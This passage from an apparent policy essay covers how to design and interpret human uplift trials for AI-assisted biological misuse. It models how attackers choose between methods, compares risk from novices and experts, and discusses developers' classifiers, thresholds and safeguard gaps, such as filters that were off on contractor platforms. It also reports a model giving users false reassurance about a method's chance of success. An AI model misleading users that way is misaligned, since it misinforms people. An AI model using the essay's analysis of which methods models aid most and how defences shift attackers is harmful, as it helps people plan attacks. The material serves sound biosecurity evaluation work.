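The organisers should first write down what kind of attacker the participants represent, because results from people who work alone for two days with no budget don't show what a funded team could do in a year. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026), a master's student at Tsinghua University, proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

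The trial needs both a minimum and a maximum level of training for novices. Gupta and colleagues, who set both limits for biology, invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants across their four fields. At that rate, recruiting 360 novices would take about 4,800 invitations, and recruiting 1,900 would take about 25,000.

Experts may already have used some of the recent methods. To check, the organisers can ask them to mark the methods they know on a long list that mixes the trial's methods with many others, so that it doesn't reveal which ones the trial uses. Experts may also pass nearly every task that suits novices, so they need harder pairs of tasks, plus a few pairs that both groups attempt so that their results can be compared.

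It is best to analyse the two populations separately. If 100 experts did eight tasks each and had success rates like those in the example, the trial could reliably detect a gap of about 16 points. That is precise enough to detect a very large gap among experts, but not to establish whether the gap differs between experts and novices.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think a representative sample is probably impossible in this kind of study, and recommend recording participants' characteristics in as much detail as ethics rules allow. Those characteristics should include skill with AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI may show little uplift now and much more after six months of practice. Active Site gave every participant four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups, which is worth copying.

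### Assignment, order and grading

A computer should assign access to the model at random within groups of people who have similar training and experience with AI. Someone outside the team should run the program, so that the organisers can't steer promising participants towards the model.

The order of the tasks should also be random. If everyone did the established tasks first, practice would improve their results on the recent ones. This wouldn't bias the comparison if both groups improved equally, but the model group could improve more because they are also learning how to use the model. If practice added 3 points for the internet group and 8 for the model group, the fixed order would add 5 points to the model's measured benefit on the recent tasks. For the same reason, participants shouldn't choose which task to do next. Active Site let its participants choose, and acknowledged that this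 made the effects on individual tasks hard to separate.

Graders shouldn't know who had a model, but a chatbot's writing style can reveal this. Participants can enter their answers in a fixed form with short fields, which hides most of the style. At the end, the graders should guess which group each answer came from. If they are right much more than half the time, they weren't really blind.

Graders will still recognise that a method is new, and they may mark unfamiliar answers too harshly. Suppose they wrongly fail half of the correct answers on recent methods. The success rates of 5% and 25% would then fall to 2.5% and 12.5%, the uplift would fall from 20 points to 10, and the gap would disappear. The organisers can detect this by mixing in answers that specialists have already confirmed as correct and comparing how often graders fail them in each class. It also helps to have at least two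 technical experts score each plan and to call in another when their scores differ too much, as Gupta and colleagues did.

### Registering the analysis

Before the first participant starts, the organisers should publish a dated plan that names the uplift gap in points as the main result. The plan should give the success standard for each task, the rules for excluding people, and the smallest gap that would matter. The organisers should count people who drop out as failures, as Active Site did. Otherwise, a group could appear to do better because its weakest members had left.

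Active Site lowered the success standard for producing the virus after the trial had ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew who had used a model. That was defensible in a trial with two groups. In a crossed trial, the organisers can see which tasks are recent even when they can't see who had the model, so they might be able to guess whether a late change would widen or narrow the gap. They should set the standards after the pilot and not change them later.

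The plan should also define what would count as finding no gap. Requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −10 and +10 points is a better standard than a lack of statistical significance, which a small trial produces easily. If the true gap were zero, the trial would need about 470 people in each group, with one task each, to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard. That is nearly the same number needed to detect a gap of 10 points.

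### Letting people choose their own method

Assigning a method makes the comparison fair, but it hides any effect a model has on which method people choose. A model may suggest a recent method that people would not otherwise have heard of, or it may recommend the older one. An extra arm can test this by giving people only the goal and letting them choose the method, again with or without a model.

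The main result in this arm is the share of people who choose a recent method. If 10% do so with the internet alone, the trial needs about 200 people in each of the two groups to detect a rise to 20%. A cheaper alternative is to give every participant one free-choice task at the start, before they have seen any methods in the assigned tasks.

Steering people towards recent methods could lower their chance of success. Suppose 10% of the internet group and 40% of the model group choose the recent method, and that the success rates from the main example apply. The internet group then succeeds 18.5% of the time and the model group 28%. If the model group had chosen methods in the same proportions as the internet group, it would have succeeded 29.5% of the time. The model helps more with recent methods, but those methods are still harder, so recommending them lowers the model group's success rate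 by 1.5 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that people who choose a recent method do as well as people assigned to one, which may be wrong if more capable people are more willing to try recent methods. The chat logs can help, as they did in Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis, because the logs record which method the model suggested first and whether the person followed the suggestion.

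### What goes wrong and how to notice

If nearly everyone passes a task, the model has little room to help. Suppose the internet group passes 90% of established tasks and 40% of recent ones. The uplift on established methods can't exceed 10 points, so a much larger uplift on recent methods may only mean that the established tasks were too easy. Tasks that almost everyone fails can hide uplift in the same way. A pilot should catch tasks that are far too easy or far too hard, but small pilots are imprecise. If four of 20 people pass, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The organisers should plan to check the overall pass rates again after the first 100 participants, without looking at the two access groups separately.

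People in the internet group may secretly use AI, probably more often on recent methods. This can hide much of the gap in uplift between recent and established methods. Suppose they use a model on 10% of established tasks and 30% of recent ones, and benefit as much as the model group does. The measured uplift then falls from 10 points to 9 on established methods and from 20 to 14 on recent ones, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. Detecting the smaller gap would take more than four times as many people.

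Some practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that organisers offer an amnesty after the trial, so that people can admit breaking the rules without penalty, and then exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea, but it is better to keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. The people who cheated were probably struggling, so removing them would make the internet group look more capable than it was. Organisers can instead use the admissions to estimate how much uplift the cheating hid. In Active Site's exit survey, only four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using language models.

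Refusals can distort the uplift gap just as they distort the knowledge gap, so the organisers should count them in the chat logs for each class. Harmless tasks should produce few refusals, so a cluster usually means a task's wording has triggered a safeguard.

The company may also change the model during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing much more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The best protection is a written promise from the company to keep one version running until the trial ends. Without that promise, the organisers can ask the model the same 50 questions every morning and look for a sudden change in its answers. Randomising the task order limits the effect on the comparison, because an update then affects both classes about equally.

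Public information about recent methods can also improve during the trial. A clear video tutorial posted halfway through, for example, could help the internet group a great deal. The organisers should search for each method again on the last day and note anything new.

### Safety review and publication

A trial of harmless tasks still needs a safety review. An ethics board can protect the participants, but it may not notice that the tasks together resemble the steps of something dangerous. Biosecurity specialists should check the whole set before recruitment begins. They should also agree on what staff will do if a participant asks the model about real weapons.

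Active Site's advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include companies that made the models in the trial. There is no sign that this affected what Active Site published, but it would be better if funders with a stake in the results advised on safety and had no vote on publication.

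The organisers can safely publish the four success rates, the number of people and tasks, the time allowed, the model versions and the refusal rates. Readers often lack this information. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that company reports don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. The organisers could share results for individual methods only with vetted researchers and government agencies, because a ranking of the methods that models help with most could be useful to an attacker. The same groups could also see the list of dangerous skills that each harmless task represents.

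The board should decide what to publish before anyone knows the results. If it waits, a company may find security reasons to withhold an embarrassing gap, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether those reasons are genuine.

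## How to judge what a difference in uplift means for risk

Uplift on a method adds risk only if somebody would choose that method once the model is available. An attacker usually picks one method, so if a model adds more successes on recent methods than on established ones in a crossed trial, a developer can't tell from this which kind of help is more dangerous.

### An attacker picks one method

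In this invented example, one unit of harm is the damage from a successful attack with the established method.

| | Chance of success | Harm if it succeeds | Expected harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Established method, no model** | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| **Established method, with model** | 3% | 1 | 0.03 |
| **Recent method, no model** | 0.1% | 5 | 0.005 |
| **Recent method, with model** | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |

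An attacker who wants to cause the most expected harm uses the established method without the model and switches to the recent one with it, which raises expected harm per attempt from 0.02 to 0.05. An attacker who only wants to succeed stays with the established method, because with the model it succeeds 3% of the time and the recent one 1%. Expected harm then rises from 0.02 to 0.03. The model therefore adds three times as much risk when the first attacker uses it. The uplift gap does not show this difference, since the uplift is 1 percentage point on the established method and 0.9 percentage points on the recent one.

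If *p* is a method's chance of success and *h* is the harm it would do, the expected harm from an attacker of the first kind is

$$\max_m \,(p_m h_m)$$

where *m* runs over the methods available. Adding up the uplift on every method would overstate the risk. In the example, expected harm rises by 0.01 on the established method and by 0.045 on the recent one, which makes 0.055, but the attacker can use only one of them and the true increase is 0.03.

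The formula also implies that, with the model's help, the recent method becomes the more harmful choice only when its chance of success passes 0.6%. A model that raised that chance from 0.1% to 0.5% would make the method five times as likely to work but add no risk through it. Above 0.6%, any further increase adds to the expected harm.

This assumes that attackers know their chances, but a model's advice can mislead them. Suppose a model convinces someone that the recent method works 1% of the time when the true figure is 0.3%. That person switches and causes an expected harm of 0.015, half that of the established method. Anthropic's reviewers found this kind of false reassurance in Mythos 5.1, so better-calibrated models could be more dangerous even without new knowledge.

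### People, attempts and defences

To get from one attempt to a yearly risk, an assessor needs three more terms:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times a \times (1-d) \times p \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of people able to try, *a* is the number of attempts each makes per year, and *d* is the share of attempts that defences stop. All three can differ between methods.

Defences often cover known methods better than new ones, since a screening list can include only what its makers know about. Suppose defences stop half of the attempts with the established method and a fifth of those with the recent one. For the attacker who wants the most harm, the model then raises expected harm per attempt from 0.01 to 0.04, a fourfold increase, compared with a 2.5-fold increase without defences.

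Improving only the defences against the established method can increase risk. If the improved defences stopped 80% of those attempts, the established method would succeed 0.6% of the time and the recent one 0.8%. Attackers who only want to succeed would then switch to the recent method too, and the expected harm from each of them would rise from 0.015 to 0.04. The improvement would reduce risk only if more than about 63% of them gave up instead of switching.

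Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated terms like these for individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic. In one scenario, a future AI system lets 10 more in every 100 science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

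The second figure has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records) gave a median estimate of 8,000. A calculation this uncertain isn't enough to decide whether to release a particular model, but it can show which assumptions matter most.

One of those assumptions is how often people try. Righetti assumed that AI would double the share of capable people without doctorates who try, perhaps because success would seem more likely. If that share stayed the same, the estimated increase in risk would be much smaller.

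### What past attackers chose

There is little research on how attackers choose between weapons, and most of it is indirect. The best-known case fits neither of the two attackers above. Righetti notes that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed several times to make biological agents such as anthrax before it turned to the nerve agent sarin. It attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The group first tried a weapon that could have done more harm, then switched to an easier one after learning how hard the first was to make. A model that helped it past those early failures might have kept it working on the more harmful weapon.

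Aum Shinrikyo was unusually persistent. Righetti estimated that 32% of attackers willing to spend at least a month on a biological weapon would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. The estimate draws on past plots, data about how lone attackers prepared, and a survey of experts and forecasters. Righetti also checked it against how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

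The past plots alone suggest that attackers are more patient, with 37% to 64% still preparing after six months. But these figures are probably too high, since plots abandoned after a few weeks seldom leave a record. The data on preparation also come overwhelmingly from shootings and bombings, whose planners may have had no interest in biology.

If most attackers do give up early, the time a method takes matters as much as its chance of success. Suppose the percentages in the invented example apply only to people who finish, and that the established method takes three months and the recent one a year. With Righetti's rates, the expected harm per person who starts is 0.0096 for the established method (0.03 × 32%) and 0.004 for the recent one (0.05 × 8%). If the model also cut the recent method to three months, its expected harm would rise to 0.016, again higher than that of the established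 method. Trials should therefore record how long people take as well as whether they succeed.

Skill alone doesn't make people choose biology as a weapon. Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The suspect was a scientist who worked with anthrax, so he would have been using something he already knew.

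Recent misuse of AI follows a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four groups that used Claude to develop conventional weapons, including a guided rocket and a drone swarm. All four worked on hardware they already understood and had access to. Criminals who broke into companies mostly looked for leaked credentials and unpatched systems, much as the UK's cyber agency found. In both cases, the model made people faster at what they were already doing.

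The Associated Press reported, in a story on the website of the Florida radio station WDBO, that Anthropic found attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, including a request for help making a virus more harmful. Companies can report only the attempts they detect, and a careful attacker with an original plan is the hardest to detect.

On balance, past attackers look more like people who want to succeed fairly soon than people who calculate expected harm, so uplift on established methods is the better guide to most attacks. But a few attackers who want to cause as much harm as possible can account for much of the risk. If one in five attackers in the first example were like this, they would cause about 29% of the expected harm with the model's help, and a larger share if the recent method were even more destructive.

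### Novices or experts

In an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people the means to kill millions and let experts cause more destruction than before. People who study the problem disagree about which danger deserves more attention.

The argument for concentrating on novices who use known methods is that there are so many novices. Righetti estimated how many people worldwide have each level of training and enough money for the equipment, how many could make a known virus, and how many of those would try.

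| | Number of people | Could make the virus, now | Could make it, with future AI | Would try each year, now | Would try, with future AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PhD in laboratory biology** | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| **Science or engineering degree** | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| **Everyone else** | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

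Multiplying across the rows gives the expected number of people a year who could make the virus and would try. People with PhDs make up just over half of that number now. With the future AI system, they would make up about a tenth, and people with science or engineering degrees would make up nearly 70%. So even if experts are the main concern today, a model that gave novices this much help would change that.

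But this result depends on the assumed gain of 10 points. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them. Novices may also be the first to give up, because they have the most to learn before they can make progress.

One reason to concentrate on experts is that they can use a new ability before novices can, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. Anthropic reports that chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it gave more useful help to users with more expertise. If a developer waits for a trial to show that novices succeed, experts may already have had the same help for a year or more.

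Experts could also do more harm with a new agent than novices could with an old one, because existing vaccines, tests and screening lists might not cover the new agent. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up experts. That uncertainty is a good reason to run more trials with experts.

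One reply is that very few experts want to carry out such an attack, and that those who do can already achieve a lot without a model. Righetti estimates that AI doubles the share of PhDs who could make a known virus, and multiplies the share of science graduates who could do so by eleven. Experts also may not be the first to benefit from every kind of help. Several testers of Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas the user knew least about.

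The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because others can copy a new method once somebody publishes or leaks it, just as attackers can use a software flaw after its disclosure. In Righetti's highest estimate, if AI helped people identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic, as well as helping with known ones, expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. That increase is three times as large as the one from help with known viruses alone, but it depends on large numbers of people already being able to make a virus.

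Others think the evidence is too thin to support either position. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the studies available by early 2025 and found them few, often speculative and sometimes poorly documented. They compared four exercises with human participants. One had no internet baseline, and the same contractor had worked on the other three. They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk and not an immediate threat, but warned readers not to take this as dismissing the risk.

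Peppin and colleagues' most useful criticism is that studies measured access to information and ignored later steps, such as obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the result. They asked researchers to analyse the whole chain. Righetti has since done this, but the wide range of the estimates partly confirms their point. Even the number of people who could do this work today is uncertain. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates of about 30,000, while Righetti's model gives 89,000.

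Their conclusion about current models is out of date, however, because the exercises used models no newer than GPT-4 and Claude 3, and later desk trials found large gains. The same researchers also recommended paying more attention to specialised biology software than to general chatbots. That distinction is getting weaker, since a general model can now run such software itself, as Mythos 5 did when it designed proteins.

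Another problem with waiting for better evidence is that nobody can ethically test the final steps of an attack. Thin evidence is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate of the risk, and to prefer safeguards that a company can relax later if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected.

### Where safeguards should be strictest

A developer should consider all the methods together when it decides on safeguards. If it blocks help with the established method but not the recent one, some attackers will switch, as they did in the example with uneven defences. Safeguards should be strictest on whichever method would become the attackers' most harmful realistic option, and the developer needs to check their next-best option before it treats the safeguards as complete.

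Refusing requests about known methods also affects fewer legitimate users than refusing requests about new ones. Very few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot for complete instructions for a known catastrophic agent, so a company can refuse nearly everyone with little harm to legitimate work. Requests for help with advanced design are harder to handle because they come mostly from scientists doing useful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying the toxic parts of snake venom. Blocking that kind of research entirely would do real harm.

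Anthropic at first accepted much of that harm. In June, it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with nearly all biology questions blocked. When a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, detected a biology question, a weaker model answered instead. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that these switches fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

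The best solution for such users is to check who they are and why they need access. Anthropic has introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. Blocking everyone else should then hinder less legitimate work, although the 2001 anthrax letters are a reminder that a qualified scientist can be the attacker. Developers should still monitor verified users' conversations, and shouldn't automatically give them help with the most dangerous subjects.

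Even strict safeguards don't reduce risk where they're switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on its platforms for human feedback, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. Many of the outside vendors that vetted them couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers that CB-1 describes. Closing such a gap probably reduces risk with less effort than making a classifier slightly stricter everywhere else.

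### Why Anthropic acted below CB-2

Anthropic's earlier safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says this was because tests had put models such as Claude Opus 4 well below the level where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By contrast, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could help well-resourced teams and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, though it placed the model below CB-2.

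The strongest sign that the model could replace a specialist came from an earlier version of the crop disease exercise. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included specialists. With so few teams, this would happen about one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, so the evidence was weak, but it gave little reassurance.

The method-choice example shows why the company was right to act anyway. A rise from 0.1% to 1% could make a more harmful method worth trying even if the team still needed its rare specialist. Anthropic kept the expanded safeguards for Mythos 5.1 for a similar reason, citing the model's advanced abilities in biology.

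Anthropic acknowledged that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting the abilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the model. Classifiers can't restrict how a stolen copy is used, so if states are the main worry about novel weapons, better security may matter more than stricter refusals.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

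Anthropic chose to extend its safeguards even though its threshold didn't require it. Another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could choose not to act on the same evidence. Some critics have therefore proposed adding warning levels between the threshold for known weapons and the one for novel weapons, with the response to each decided in advance.

Their main argument is that the burden of proof is uneven. A company can conclude that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 by finding one step where it is weak, but to conclude that it has, the company needs evidence that the model can help all the way from the design of an agent to its use, which nobody can test directly. Honest assessors will therefore tend to conclude that a model falls short, even as it gets better at every other step.

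The proposed levels would instead depend on separate obstacles and on things a company can measure, such as how long a team takes or how many of the model's mistakes an expert has to correct. This makes sense if success requires several steps. Suppose there are four steps and a team has a 30% chance of completing each, which gives it a 0.8% chance of completing all four. A model that raised the chance of completing one step to 90% would triple the overall chance to 2.4%, although the other three steps would be as hard as before. The biosecurity experts Righetti interviewed described the real obstacles similarly, as layers of defence, none of which blocks every attempt.

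A company could, for example, restrict help with advanced biology to verified users once general biologists using the model match specialists in an exercise with at least 20 teams. It could require stronger protection against theft once expert teams using the model finish harmless design projects in a quarter of the usual time. These thresholds are debatable, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept to them.

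Adding levels also increases the chance of a false alarm. If a company used five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that should trigger none would have about a 23% chance of triggering at least one. After a first alarm, it would be sensible for the company to run a larger test and restrict the model temporarily, making the restrictions permanent only if the larger test confirmed the result. The company could also weaken a level just before a model reached it, so it should explain any change publicly and apply it only to later models.

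### What a null result permits

Before relying on a trial that found no significant uplift, a developer should work out the smallest gain that would matter and check whether the trial's confidence interval excludes it. The laboratory trial's upper limit was 6.9 points, below the 10 points in Righetti's scenario, which is decent evidence that models from mid-2025 hadn't reached that level with novices. The trial doesn't rule out a gain of 3 points, so it isn't enough if a gain that small would be unacceptable.

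Some dangerous gains are too small for any realistic trial to detect. In the first example, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to reliably detect the rise from 2% to 3% on the established method, and about 1,050 in each to detect the rise from 0.1% to 1% on the recent one. A trial with 150 participants would almost certainly show no significant difference on either, even though the expected harm from some attackers had more than doubled. Easier stand-in tasks can help because more people succeed at them, which makes a difference easier to detect, but someone must then estimate how the gain would carry over to the harder task.

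A null result on established methods can't justify removing safeguards on recent or unpublished ones, and a result from novices can't justify giving experts unrestricted access. At most, these results support a narrow change, such as letting a model answer more student questions about the techniques in the trial. The developer would still need to repeat the trial with each much stronger model, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back participants in 2025. That year's null result is therefore a poor reason to relax the safeguards on a model released in December 2026.
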